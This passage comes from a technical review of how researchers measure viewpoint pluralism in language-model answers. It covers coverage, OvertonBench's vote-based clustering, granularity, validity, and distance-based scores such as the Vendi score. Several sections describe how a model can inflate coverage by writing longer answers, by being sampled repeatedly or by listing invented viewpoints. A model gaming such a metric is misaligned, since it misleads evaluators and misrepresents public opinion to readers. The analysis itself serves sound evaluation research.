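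Some of the high counts may be defensible, though. Nie and colleagues describe an enriched argument that online video games have extra features which make them more enjoyable than board games. It also mentions rich storylines and convenience, which overlap with other arguments on the Kialo list. A model that counted these separately would be marked wrong, even though its count would be defensible. People gave the expected count less than half the time, and their average error was slightly larger than that of the two best models. The task seems hard partly because more than one count is often reasonable.

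In the polarity check, every model failed on the same 34 examples, and 20 of these conceded something to one side before arguing for the other. For example, some texts on legalising cannabis began with its health risks or high taxes before arguing for legalisation, and models often classified them as opposed. It is hard to tell how much concessions matter in general without knowing how common they were in the examples that models got right. But concessions are common in ordinary chatbot answers, and a judge that misread "Shopkeepers fear losing customers, but people who arrive by bus spend money too" could record it as support for V4.

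The models in this test are several generations old, and current ones would probably do better. But better models would not remove the uncertainty about how many opinions a paragraph contains when people themselves disagree about it.

A judge may also err in the other direction. When Mundada and colleagues checked 100 of their judge's decisions against human ratings, most disagreements arose because the judge accepted a related but subtly different opinion as a match. So models count one opinion as several and accept different opinions as matches, and both errors make an answer look more pluralistic than it is.

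### Clustering people by their votes

All these methods group texts. The alternative is to group people and use their votes to see which opinions belong together. Poole-Dayan and colleagues did this for their benchmark, OvertonBench, with 1,208 people in the United States and 60 questions. Each person answered three questions in writing, then voted "agree", "disagree" or "neutral" on at least ten other people's answers to each. Each question therefore had about 60 participants.

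The researchers adapted a program from Polis, a system for large online discussions in which people vote on each other's statements. It works roughly as follows:

1. It records agreement as 1, disagreement as −1 and a neutral vote as 0, and leaves missing votes blank.
2. It measures how differently two people voted, using only the statements on which both voted and adjusting for how many statements each person skipped.
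3. It groups people with similar votes, creates new groups for anyone far from every existing group, and merges groups that are nearly the same.
4. It repeats this with different settings and keeps the result with the highest average *silhouette score*.

The silhouette score of one person is:

silhouette = (b − a) / max(a, b)

Here, a is the person's average distance from others in the same group, and b is the average distance from the nearest other group. A score near 1 means the groups are well separated, and a score near 0 means they overlap. The average across the 60 questions was 0.38, which Poole-Dayan and colleagues describe as moderate separation.

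The researchers asked the people in each group to rate how well an answer represented their own view, and counted the viewpoint as covered if the average rating was at least 4 out of 5. The people who hold V2 therefore decide whether an answer expresses it, so no separate judge is needed. This also keeps a judge's biases and almost all influence from models out of the grouping. The exception is that a language model wrote the eight statements that the first participants voted on for 45 of the 60 questions.

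People approved of 85% of the statements they voted on from their own group and 49% of those from other groups. Poole-Dayan and colleagues treat this difference as strong evidence that the groups are real viewpoints, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. The program formed the groups from these same votes, so it would have put people who approved of each other's statements together anyway.

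Votes also show whether people agree more clearly than they show why. A resident who opposes the charge because of its cost to poor people may agree with one who opposes it because of its effect on shops. If enough residents do, V2 and V4 will end up as one group. Ratings also apply to the whole answer, so they can't show that X spends three statements on V1 and only one on V3. Vote-based groups are therefore better suited to measuring coverage than calibration.

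The method can also produce very small groups. On the 15 political questions, the number of groups ranged from 3 to 19. For the question about gay conversion therapy, the program found 13 groups, and the published shares imply that 61 people took part. Two of the groups had 50 members between them, and the other 11 had one member each. An answer that satisfied only the two large groups would represent 82% of the participants, but its coverage would be 2/13, or 0.15. Some of the 11 people in single-member groups may well hold distinct viewpoints, but a few unusual votes out of about ten are weak evidence of that.

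Collecting votes is expensive, but sometimes they already exist. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) uses the same kind of clustering on lawmakers' roll-call votes to divide simulated lawmakers into factions. A city council's voting record could similarly help with the road charge, although it would show councillors' opinions rather than residents'.

### How finely should one divide viewpoints?

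Even with a method that made no mistakes, researchers would still have to decide how different two opinions must be to count as two viewpoints. This choice of *granularity* can change the score of an unchanged answer. The table shows the coverage of X and Y under five ways of dividing the same opinions. It assumes that when V1 or V2 is split, Y's single statement expresses only one of the narrower views.

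| Division of the viewpoints | Coverage of X | Coverage of Y |
|---|---|---|
| The original five | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| V1 and V2 merged | 2/4 = 0.50 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| V2 and V4 merged | 3/4 = 0.75 | 4/4 = 1.00 |
| V1 split into two views, both stated in X | 4/6 = 0.67 | 5/6 = 0.83 |
| V1 split into three views and V2 into two, all stated in X | 6/8 = 0.75 | 5/8 = 0.63 |

A program that clusters sentences by subject could merge V1 and V2, even though they take opposite sides. A for-or-against label would merge V2 and V4. The last row counts each of X's six statements as a separate viewpoint, as an overcounting judge might, and this puts X ahead of Y. So granularity can affect which answer scores higher as well as the size of the scores, and comparing two models on the same reference set doesn't remove the problem.

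Merging or splitting viewpoints can raise or lower an answer's coverage, depending on which viewpoints the answer expresses. Merging two viewpoints that it expresses lowers its coverage, unless it already covers every viewpoint. Merging one that it expresses with one that it omits raises its coverage, because the answer now gets credit for both. Splitting a viewpoint raises coverage if the answer states both halves and lowers it otherwise.

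Other measures change too. If V1 and V2 merge, the effective number of viewpoints in X falls from about 2.7 to 1.6.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues also use a second version of their score that weights each viewpoint by the share of people who hold it, which removes part of the problem. X expresses viewpoints that 85% of residents hold, and that share stays the same if V1 and V2 merge or if V1 splits into views that X states in full. But if V2 and V4 merge, the share rises to 95%, because X gets credit for the shopkeepers' view without stating it.

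The level of analysis can greatly affect coverage scores. Majer and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 write book reviews in the voices of different invented people. The reviews covered 97.9% of the sentence clusters found in human reviews. The researchers then sorted whole reviews into five broad groups by the mix of subjects they discussed, and coverage fell to 33.8%. Coverage can be lower even with fewer, broader groups because a set of reviews can mention nearly every subject somewhere and still combine them in the same few ways. The comparison changes both the number of groups and the item being grouped, from a sentence to a whole review, so it doesn't isolate the effect of granularity.

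The length of the list may also matter. When Fu and colleagues asked a small Qwen model for several perspectives on a situation, its average entailment score was 33.2 out of 100 where the list had five perspectives and 24.6 where it had ten. However, the two list lengths came from different situations, and those with longer lists may have been harder. In OvertonBench, questions with more groups had only slightly lower coverage (correlation −0.17).

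A cleaner test would score the same answers against several divisions of the same opinions. A rule for when to split opinions would also help. One possible rule is to count two opinions as separate viewpoints if people who hold one would not feel represented by a statement of the other. Under this rule, V2 and V4 should stay separate if a shopkeeper who fears losing customers would not feel represented by the statement that the charge is hard on the poor. Some cases will still be borderline, so researchers should choose the division before they see any answers and report how much the scores change under reasonable alternatives. For X, the scores range from 0.50 to 0.75 across the divisions in the table.

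## Does coverage measure Overton pluralism?

Coverage is easy to calculate once researchers have agreed on a list of viewpoints. But a high score may not mean the answer is pluralistic in the Overton sense, because a model can raise its coverage by writing more, answering more often, or listing every position it can.

### From search results to answers

The measure comes from research on search engines. A search can return ten relevant documents that all make the same point, and traditional measures give this list a high score because they judge each document separately. Zhai, Cohen and Lafferty (2003), in *Beyond Independent Relevance*, had in mind a student surveying machine learning, who wants documents on as many different approaches as possible. They proposed *subtopic recall*:

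subtopic recall at K = (different subtopics in the first K documents) / (all subtopics of the topic)

They used 20 topics and 210,158 Financial Times articles. Human assessors had listed each topic's subtopics and recorded which articles covered them. One topic, the applications of robotics, had 35 subtopics, including spot-welding and controlling inventory. *Result Diversification in Search and Recommendation* (2022) gives the same formula for recommended lists, with items in place of documents.

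Poole-Dayan and colleagues use almost the same formula in OvertonBench, but for a single answer:

coverage = (viewpoints the answer represents) / (viewpoints in the reference set)

A model's score is its average coverage over all questions. In the road-charge example, X expresses three of the five viewpoints and scores 0.60, Y scores 1.00 and Z 0.20. Z's varied wording doesn't raise its score, because each viewpoint counts only once.

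The main difference between the two formulas is that OvertonBench's has no K. Subtopic recall is always computed over a stated number of documents, K, so the lists being compared have equal length. Answers can be compared the same way if each statement is treated as a document. In the table, X is assumed to give its three V1 statements first, then its two V2 statements, then V3.

| Answer | Coverage after 3 statements | After 5 statements | Whole answer |
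|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Z | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

After three statements, X is no better than Z. Zhai and colleagues also measured how efficiently a list reaches a given recall, dividing the number of documents a perfect list would need by the number the actual list needed. A perfect answer would reach 0.60 in three statements, as Y does, so Y scores 1. X takes six statements and scores 0.5.

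Zhai and colleagues admitted that decisions about how finely to divide a topic and whether a document covers a subtopic are subjective. They also pointed out that a yes-or-no judgement ignores partial coverage. Both problems also apply to measuring coverage of viewpoints.

### Should common viewpoints count for more?

Plain coverage gives V5, which 5% of residents hold, the same weight as V1, which 40% hold. *Prevalence-weighted coverage* instead adds up the shares of residents whose viewpoints the answer represents. X scores 0.40 + 0.30 + 0.15 = 0.85, Y scores 1.00 and Z scores 0.40.

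Weighting also predates language models, and *CoverageBench* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier versions. In the pyramid method for judging summaries, several assessors list the facts a good summary should contain, and a fact counts for more if more assessors list it. In a series of Japanese search evaluations, assessors voted on how likely each meaning of an ambiguous query was. These weights represent how important or likely something is to a reader, whereas OvertonBench's weights represent how many people hold a view. The analogy is not exact, because a rare view can still be important to someone trying to understand a debate.

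An example from Poole-Dayan and colleagues shows how much plain and weighted coverage can differ. They asked whether the government should regulate carbon emissions strictly or let companies emit carbon to grow the economy. They describe three groups of participants: 49 who wanted strict rules, 3 who wanted a balance with economic costs, and 8 who opposed regulation. The answer from OpenAI's o4-mini represented only the first group, and the answer from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick represented only the second. Both answers have a plain coverage of 0.33, but weighted coverage is 0.82 for o4-mini and 0.05 for Llama 4 Maverick.

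The detailed results for climate policy list four groups, and the shares imply that the fourth had one member. Including this group lowers the plain coverage of both answers from 0.33 to 0.25, but lowers o4-mini's weighted coverage only from 0.82 to 0.80.

Plain coverage is closer to the definition of Overton pluralism, which requires every reasonable answer, including unpopular ones. But this is an advantage only if every group on the list belongs there, and a group of one participant out of 61 is weak evidence that a view is reasonable. Under weighted coverage, such groups barely affect the score, but X can score 0.85 while leaving out two genuine viewpoints. Neither version measures how much space an answer gives each viewpoint, so Y gets a perfect weighted score even though it gives V5 as much space as V1.

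### What OvertonBench found

OvertonBench's 1,208 participants matched the US population in age, gender, ethnicity and political party. Fifteen of the 60 questions are about US politics, such as tariffs and gun control. The other 45 are about values and everyday life, for example whether soulmates are real and whether children should look after their parents in old age.

Poole-Dayan and colleagues put the questions to eight models current in 2025. Each participant read all eight answers to three questions. For each answer, they were asked "To what extent is your perspective represented in this response?" and gave a rating from 1 (not at all) to 5 (fully). This produced 28,992 ratings. A viewpoint counts as covered if its group's average rating is at least 4.

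This rule is a little stricter than the definition it implements, which requires only that a majority of the people who hold a viewpoint feel represented. If six people in a group of ten rate an answer 5 and the other four rate it 2, most of them feel represented, but the average is 3.8 and the viewpoint does not count. The rule can almost never count a viewpoint without a majority feeling represented, because an average of 4 requires at least half the group to give a 4 or a 5.

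The table shows the scores after a statistical adjustment for the difficulty of each question.

| Model | Plain: all 60 | Plain: politics | Plain: values | Weighted: all 60 | Weighted: politics | Weighted: values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.62 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.40 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 0.44 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.56 |
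| GPT-4.1 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| o4-mini | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.39 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

Averaged across models, answers represented about two-fifths of the viewpoints (a plain score of 0.39), and about half the participants held those viewpoints (a weighted score of 0.48). Most differences between models were small. In the plain scores for all 60 questions, only Gemma 3 27B, which scored lowest, differed clearly from the average.

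Poole-Dayan and colleagues compare these scores with those of two hypothetical models. The first satisfies exactly one group per question and gets a plain score of 0.169, which all eight real models beat. The second satisfies only the largest group and gets a weighted score of 0.524, which is higher than the scores of seven of the eight real models. Only DeepSeek V3 did better, with 0.530.

They suggest that people in a large group may disagree about whether an answer represents them, which makes an average rating of 4 hard to reach. This seems plausible, and it also means the rule is easier to meet for small groups, since a group of one needs only a single rating of 4. The imaginary model also has an unfair advantage because it is assumed to satisfy the largest group, while a real one-sided answer would need an average rating of 4 from that group.

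Both scores are worth reporting because models that represent the same number of groups on a question can represent very different shares of the participants. When asked about Russia as an ally, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick each represented four of the eight groups, but Claude's four groups contained 7% of the participants, while Llama's contained 86%.

The ranking depends heavily on the subject of the questions. On politics, o4-mini had the highest plain score and DeepSeek V3 the lowest. On values, DeepSeek V3 came first and o4-mini second from last. DeepSeek V3 leads overall largely because three-quarters of the questions are about values. If both sets counted equally, o4-mini would come first and DeepSeek V3 would fall to the middle. o4-mini also came first in an earlier version of the study by Poole-Dayan and colleagues, which had 100 participants and 30 questions. It therefore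 makes little sense to call any of these models the most pluralistic without naming the subject.

All eight models had lower plain scores on politics than on values, and all but one also had lower weighted scores. Poole-Dayan and colleagues link this to the larger number of groups on the political questions, which averaged 9.6, compared with 7.1 on the values questions. However, the number of groups was only weakly related to coverage, so something else about political questions probably matters too.

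Human ratings exist only for these older models. In June 2026, the leaderboard kept by Poole-Dayan and colleagues still listed the original eight. They used an automated judge to estimate plain scores for three newer models on the political questions. These estimates do not suggest steady improvement. Grok 4 scored 0.35, GPT-5.1 0.33, and Gemini 3 Pro 0.19, the lowest of all 11 models.

### Being mentioned and feeling represented

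Poole-Dayan first tried to detect viewpoints by entailment, but found that this failed on longer texts and on sentences with several claims. Asking people whether they feel represented avoids this problem and sets a higher standard than mention alone. A search assessor could reasonably say that the earlier sentence about shopkeepers and bus passengers covers the subtopic of shops, but few shopkeepers who hold V4 would feel that it represents them.

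A judge can make a similar distinction without human ratings. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) uses a language model to sort each argument on a list by whether the answer asserts it, mentions it only to reject it, or leaves it out. Only asserted arguments count towards coverage, so the sentence about shopkeepers does not cover V4. This rule fits Overton pluralism better than subtopic recall does, because the definition requires a range of answers, not just topics.

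But whether people feel represented may depend on more than whether an answer includes their viewpoint. Only one of Y's five statements supports the charge for the sake of traffic and clean air. A resident who holds V1 might give Y a 3 because most of it argues for other viewpoints. If every group reacted this way, Y would have a coverage of 0, while Z could satisfy the V1 group and score 0.20. The measure would then rank the two answers in the opposite order from the definition.

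It is hard to tell how often this happens. On gun control, seven of the eight models represented none of the six groups, and o4-mini represented two. The answers may have set out every side carefully without fully satisfying anyone, or they may have been too vague to set out any side properly. To find out, one could have a judge label the viewpoints each of these answers asserts, then compare the labels with the ratings.

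The threshold of 4 is also a choice. Poole-Dayan and colleagues tried four lower values, down to 3.6, and the same three models stayed on top in the full set of questions. The order of the other models was less stable. For plain coverage, the typical rank correlation with the original order was 0.64, which means about 5 of the 28 pairs of models swapped places. This is not surprising, since most of the models had very similar scores, but it is another reason not to read much into small differences.

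### Longer answers

If coverage depends only on which viewpoints an answer asserts, adding a statement can raise it but never lower it. A model can therefore improve its score by writing more.

Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan measured this effect with eight models and 28 debate topics, such as whether to abolish capital punishment. Their reference set was an existing list of 243 arguments by a professional debater, with up to seven on each side of a topic. Each model answered every question five times at each word limit (50, 100, 150, 200 and 1,000) and five times with no limit. Coverage rose with the word limit for every model. Even at 1,000 words, no model asserted more than 58.4% of the arguments on average.

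With the same 1,000-word limit, Grok 4 wrote 280 words on average and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 881, so part of the difference in their coverage reflects how much they wrote. Every model also wrote at least 1.4 times as much with this limit as with no limit, apparently because it treated the limit as a suggested length. A small change in the instructions can therefore change the coverage of the same model.

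Answer length varies just as much in other comparisons. Fu and colleagues set no length limit, and the models' average answer length ranged from 162 to 897 tokens (words or pieces of words). OvertonBench's adjusted scores account for question difficulty but not answer length, and Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effect of wordiness on the ratings to future research.

Summarisation researchers avoided some of this trouble by giving every system the same maximum length, as Samuel and colleagues note in their history of coverage measures. The results for Grok 4 and Claude suggest that a maximum is not enough when models fall short of it by different amounts. A better method is to compare answers of similar actual length, as Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan also do, or to calculate coverage after a fixed number of statements. The second option does not penalise a model for wordy sentences.

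Coverage should also be compared at each model's normal answer length, because that is the length users get. If one model normally writes enough to cover all five viewpoints, its users see more of the debate. The equal-length comparison is still useful for measuring how well a model uses its space.

### More answers

Pooling several answers has a similar effect. Consider again the imaginary model that argues for one randomly chosen viewpoint at a time, in the residents' proportions. If it answers n times, the expected coverage of the pooled answers is:

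expected coverage = (1/5) × Σ [1 − (1 − p)ⁿ]

Here p is the share of residents who hold each viewpoint, and the sum runs over all five viewpoints. Expected coverage is 0.20 for one answer, 0.59 for five answers and 0.90 for twenty. The same model gives every answer, and each answer takes a single side.

In Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan's study, for example, each model gave 20 answers per topic under the four shortest length limits. Between 65% and 75% of the arguments, depending on the model, appeared in at least one of these short answers, but for no model did a single long answer contain more than 58.4% of them on average.

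The same effect complicates one of OvertonBench's best-known results. Poole-Dayan and colleagues counted a viewpoint as covered if any of the eight models represented it, and found a pooled coverage of 0.687 unweighted and 0.768 weighted. They conclude that even together, the models miss a substantial part of the Overton window. That is fair, since no answer represented about three in ten viewpoints. But the rise from 0.39 to 0.687 does not show that the models complement each other. Eight answers give every group eight chances to reach an average of 4, which matters most for groups of one or two people. Without the pooled coverage of eight answers from a single model, we can't tell how much of the rise comes from using different models.

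Coverage also depends on how researchers collect the answers. In Majer and colleagues' experiment with generated book reviews, every model covered more subjects when it wrote as different invented people than when it wrote repeatedly with more randomness.

Five randomly chosen residents would be expected to hold only 59% of the road-charge viewpoints between them, the same as five answers from the imaginary model. A pooled coverage of 0.59 from five one-sided answers is therefore as good as one could expect from five people, even though it is well below the maximum of 1. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) notes that Majer and colleagues compared models' reviews with human samples of the same size in this way.

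Even with this correction, pooled coverage doesn't measure Overton pluralism, which is defined by what a single answer presents. Most people will also read only one answer. To measure Overton pluralism, researchers can still ask a model the same question many times, but they should calculate coverage for each answer and then average the results.

### Invented viewpoints

A model can also raise its coverage by guessing. If it lists enough positions, some will match the reference set, and the rest cost it nothing. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend reporting coverage together with validity:

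coverage = (viewpoints in both the answer and the reference set) / (viewpoints in the reference set)

validity = (viewpoints in both the answer and the reference set) / (viewpoints in the answer)

If someone adds five positions to Y that no resident holds, such as charging only red cars, Y's coverage stays at 1.00 but its validity falls from 1.00 to 0.50. Validity is not enough by itself, because Z has a validity of 1.00 despite giving only one viewpoint.

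In OvertonBench, Poole-Dayan and colleagues formally define an answer as Overton-pluralistic if the set of viewpoints it contains equals the set of reasonable ones. This definition seems to require both coverage and validity, but OvertonBench measures only coverage. A coverage of 1 shows that the answer contains every reasonable viewpoint, but a validity of 1 is also needed to show that it contains no others.

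Some invented viewpoints do more harm than others. An answer that says the city could charge only red cars wastes a few seconds of the reader's time, but one that says "some residents" want this misrepresents local opinion. Training a model only to raise coverage would not discourage such claims. Low validity may also just mean that the reference set is incomplete, so someone should read the unmatched viewpoints before treating them as inventions.

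Comparing answers at equal length reduces the incentive to guess, because each invented viewpoint takes up a statement that could have expressed a real one. An answer with five statements can't cover all five road-charge viewpoints if it invents even one, but an answer with ten has room for all five and five inventions. Longer answers therefore need a separate check for invented viewpoints. OvertonBench's ratings can't show which viewpoints are invented, because participants judged only whether an answer represented their own perspective. Researchers would also have to list the viewpoints in each answer and find out whether anybody holds them.

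## Do distance-based diversity scores capture viewpoints?

Coverage and validity both require someone to list the viewpoints people hold. Intra-list diversity only requires a way to measure how far apart two statements are, which makes it an attractive shortcut for written answers. The score can still be wrong if the distances are misleading or the formula combines them badly. We can use the road-charge labels to test the formula on its own, before a program estimates distances from text.

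### Scores with perfect labels

The formula averages over pairs:

intra-list diversity = (sum of the distances between all pairs of statements) / (number of pairs)

Suppose the distance between two statements is 0 if they express the same viewpoint and 1 otherwise. X has six statements and therefore 15 pairs. Both statements express V1 in three of these pairs and V2 in one, which leaves 11 pairs at distance 1 and a score of 11/15, or 0.73. Y scores 1 because the statements in every pair express different viewpoints, and Z scores 0.

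Coverage ranks the three answers in the same order as intra-list diversity does, but this is partly coincidence. An answer with one statement of V1 and one of V2 would also have an intra-list diversity of 1, because its only pair differs. Intra-list diversity measures how rarely the statements in a list repeat a viewpoint, and a short list can avoid repetition with very few viewpoints.

The effective number, the exponential of the *entropy* −Σ p ln p, doesn't have this problem. It is 2 for the answer with two statements and 5 for Y.

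| | X | Y | Z | All residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intra-list diversity | 0.733 | 1 | 0 | 0.715 |
| Effective number of viewpoints | 2.75 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

The last column treats each resident as one statement. Two residents chosen at random would hold different viewpoints 71.5% of the time, so X has a slightly higher intra-list diversity than the city, even though it leaves out two of the city's viewpoints.

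Y scores higher than the city on both measures, which is good only if every viewpoint deserves equal space. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe two competing ideals in media research: content can reflect the proportions found in society, or it can give all people and ideas equal attention. Maximising diversity suits only the equal-attention ideal. For proportional content, an effective number of 4.0 would be a better target than 5, but it would not guarantee the right proportions. An answer that swapped the city's shares of V1 and V5 would also score 4.0, because entropy does not depend on which viewpoint has which share.

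### The Vendi score

The effective number requires labels, because it is calculated from the share of each viewpoint. Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, extended it to items that are only more or less similar. For an answer with n statements, it works as follows:

1. Give every pair of statements a similarity, usually from 0 to 1, and arrange the results in a table (a matrix) with n rows and n columns. Each statement has a similarity of 1 to itself.
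2. Divide every entry by n and find the *eigenvalues* of the matrix, written λ. These are n numbers that summarise how far the statements fall into separate groups. They are never negative and add up to 1, so they can stand in for the shares.
3. Calculate the effective number from them:

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

If two statements have a similarity of 1 when they express the same viewpoint and 0 otherwise, the eigenvalues for X are 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 and three zeros. The first three are the shares of V1, V2 and V3, so the Vendi score equals the effective number, 2.75. Two partly similar statements count as between one and two statements, about 1.75 if their similarity is 0.5 and about 1.4 if it is 0.8.

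*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) adds a setting that controls how much common items dominate the score. With perfect labels, the lowest setting counts the viewpoints present, which gives 3 for X. The highest uses only the largest share, which gives 2 because half of X is about V1. *Cousins* recommends low settings for measuring diversity because they respond more to rare items. This seems right for pluralism too, since a measure that barely responds to V5 would not show whether a model had dropped it.

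### Average distance and the middle ground

Average distance can fall when an answer adds a viewpoint that lies between two others. Suppose V1 and V2 are at distance 1, and V3, the view that a charge is acceptable under certain conditions, is halfway between them. An answer that states V1 twice and V2 twice has an intra-list diversity of 0.67. Replacing one of the V2 statements with V3 lowers the score to 0.58, even though the answer now has three viewpoints instead of two. The same change raises the Vendi score from 2.0 to 2.4 (taking similarity as one minus distance).

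Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *A Critical Reexamination of Intra-List Distance and Dispersion*, proved that a list with the greatest possible average distance between its items can contain exact duplicates. They also had a program pick 128 of 1,000 points scattered inside an ellipse, each time adding the point that most increased the average distance. All the chosen points lay at the two ends of the ellipse. Lists of films and magazines chosen this way also contained many nearly identical items. On a contested question, a list of viewpoints chosen this way could repeat the two most opposed positions and leave out conditional ones like V3.

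Ohsaka and Togashi also examined *dispersion*, the smallest distance between any two items in a list. Choosing items for high dispersion spreads them out well, but a single repeated viewpoint reduces the score to 0, so X and Z would tie. A compromise between the two measures, which gives little extra credit once items are far enough apart, also produced well-spread lists, but they warn against using it to compare lists because a random selection could get the highest score.

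Friedman and Dieng found a similar problem in chemistry. Average distance ranked one program for generating molecules among the most diverse, while the Vendi score ranked it last. The program had produced several clusters of identical or nearly identical molecules, but the average distance was still high because the clusters were far apart.

The Vendi score is therefore the better formula, though not a perfect one. Mironov and Prokhorenkova (2024), in *Measuring Diversity*, list three properties that a reliable measure should have. Roughly, the score should rise when items move further apart (monotonicity), a new item should add more than a duplicate (uniqueness), and small changes in distance should have small effects (continuity). No existing measure had all three. They constructed two that do, but both take too long to compute for large collections. This may not matter for an answer with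 six statements.

### Replacing labels with embeddings

Without labels, researchers usually estimate distances from embeddings. They calculate the *cosine similarity* of two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction, and often subtract it from 1 to get the distance. *More Is Not More* (2026) applies this to opinions. A language model extracts individual opinions from each answer, a second model turns them into embeddings, and a program calculates the average distance, the number of clusters and the Vendi score.

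Agreement among the three scores is not strong evidence, because they all depend on the same embeddings. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that its Vendi score and average distance use the same similarity matrix, so agreement between them is not independent confirmation.

Embeddings work quite well when items differ in subject. In *Exploiting LLMs to Improve Recommendation Diversity*, Yilmaz, Cankaya and colleagues reordered film recommendations and measured diversity with both language-model similarities and genre labels. The two measures ranked the reordering methods similarly. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), the Vendi score matched the majority view of human judges on the diversity of sets of proposals 87% of the time. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Commonsense Generation* (2025) found content-based measures more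 reliable than wording-based ones, although a random set of sentences could score as diverse on both.

Viewpoints on a single question are harder to tell apart by embedding distance than texts on different subjects. They differ mostly in wording and in stance (the side a statement takes), and embeddings tend to be too sensitive to wording and not sensitive enough to stance.

Suppose the statements in Z use such different words that every pair has a similarity of 0.6. The statements in Y all repeat phrases about charging drivers to enter the centre, so every pair has a similarity of 0.7. Z then has a higher intra-list diversity (0.40 versus 0.30) and a higher Vendi score (3.2 versus 2.4). Even if every pair in both answers had a similarity of 0.7, Z would have a Vendi score of 2.6 because it has one more statement. A model could therefore raise its Vendi score by repeatedly rephrasing the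 same viewpoint.

*Diversity-Enhanced Reasoning for Subjective Questions* (2025) reports that average embedding similarity was too sensitive to word choice to measure how much opinions from different roles varied. But the measure that replaced it combined features such as vocabulary, sentence length and sentence pattern, which describe wording even more directly.

### Stance and negation

The opposite error is to treat contradictory statements as nearly the same. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compares the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with its negation and with a paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", which people had judged almost equivalent to it. Eight of nine embedding models rated the negation as closer to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth rated the two as equally close.

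Cao then tested ten models on many such sentences. In the easier test, they had to tell a paraphrase from a simple negation, where guessing would be right half the time. The widely used model all-mpnet-base-v2 was right 71% of the time, and eight newer general-purpose models averaged 77%. The harder test combined negations with opposites, as in "not expensive" and "cheap", and had three choices. The newer models averaged 59%, but all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 31%, slightly below the 33% expected from guessing. A much larger model, tested separately, reached 82%, so the severity of the problem varies widely between models.

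Longer sentences can make negation harder to detect from similarity scores, because a word like "not" makes up less of the sentence. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants that differ only in whether funding "may" or "may very well" be available. Their similarity was 0.96, and negating one of them raised it to 0.98.

People who disagree rarely just negate each other, so tests with real arguments are more relevant. In *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval*, Sparacino, Toni and Dejl (2026) tested three embedding models on finding arguments for or against a claim. With the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-8B, 39.7% of the retrieved arguments were about the right claim but took the wrong side. A model that ignored stance would get about 50% wrong if both sides had equally many arguments. Adding a second model to reorder the results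 only reduced the error to 38.5%.

These models had explicit instructions about which side to find. A diversity score usually compares two statements without such instructions, so it may well separate the sides even less clearly.

Embedding scores are also hard to interpret because they depend on the model. Yilmaz and colleagues measured distances within the same film lists using a large language model and a smaller embedding model trained to imitate it. The average distance was 0.75 with the language model and 0.38 with the embedding model. An intra-list diversity of 0.4 therefore means little without other lists' scores from the same model.

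### Can a better distance solve the problem?

Cao gave more weight to the parts of an embedding that best distinguish paraphrases from negations. With only 200 training examples, this raised the newer models' average on the harder test from 59% to 74%. Sparacino and colleagues instead retrained the models on pairs of arguments about the same claim, one for and one against. This cut Qwen3's stance error from 39.7% to 2%, but the improvement came partly at the expense of matching the topic. On another set of arguments, the share of results that took the requested side on the wrong topic rose from 5.6% to 12.9%.

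This side effect was smaller for Qwen3 when the training also included unrelated arguments and artificial arguments that reversed a stance while changing few words. But the two smaller models lost much of their improvement on stance. So training can produce an embedding that reflects both, but a researcher needs to test for both kinds of error.

Another approach is to build a distance specifically for opinions. *Towards Quantifying the Distance between Opinions* (2020) compares the positive or negative feelings two texts express about their subjects, and reports much better results than existing methods. This might separate V2 from V4, because V2 is about people with little money and V4 is about shops. It might handle V5 poorly, because V5's supporters are negative about the charge only because they want something stronger.

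*Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) describes two measures that avoid cosine distance. One is the average probability that two outputs contradict each other, and the other is the number of groups of equivalent outputs. Contradiction is a poor measure of viewpoint diversity because different viewpoints can be compatible. For example, one answer might say that a charge would clean the air and another that it would fall hardest on poor people, and both could be true. Counting groups of equivalent statements comes close to counting viewpoints, but it still leaves the problem of deciding when two statements are equivalent.

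News recommender researchers often add labels instead. *Informfully Recommenders* (Heitz, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides tools that label articles with sentiment, topics and political parties before measuring diversity, because news datasets rarely include this information. Labelling language model answers in the same way would make sense whenever a reliable list of viewpoints is available.

Researchers should test a distance on answers like Y and Z before using it to measure viewpoint diversity. *Evaluating the Evaluation of Diversity in Natural Language Generation* (2020) provides a suitable design. In that study, people wrote sets of responses with either similar or varied content, and varied the wording in both. A version for viewpoints could ask people to write six arguments for one position, or one argument for each of six positions. A score that captures viewpoint diversity should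 be higher for the second kind of set.

### Comparing models' reach with human writing

Distances can also show how much of the range of human writing a model reaches. In *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, Yang, Wenger and So used them in this way for three creative tasks: thinking of uses for a rope, listing ten words as unrelated as possible, and writing short Harry Potter fan fiction. The method does not need a list of categories, but it does need a large sample of human responses, which it uses as follows:

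1. Divide the human responses at random into two equal groups, a reference group and a comparison group, and collect the same number of responses from a model.
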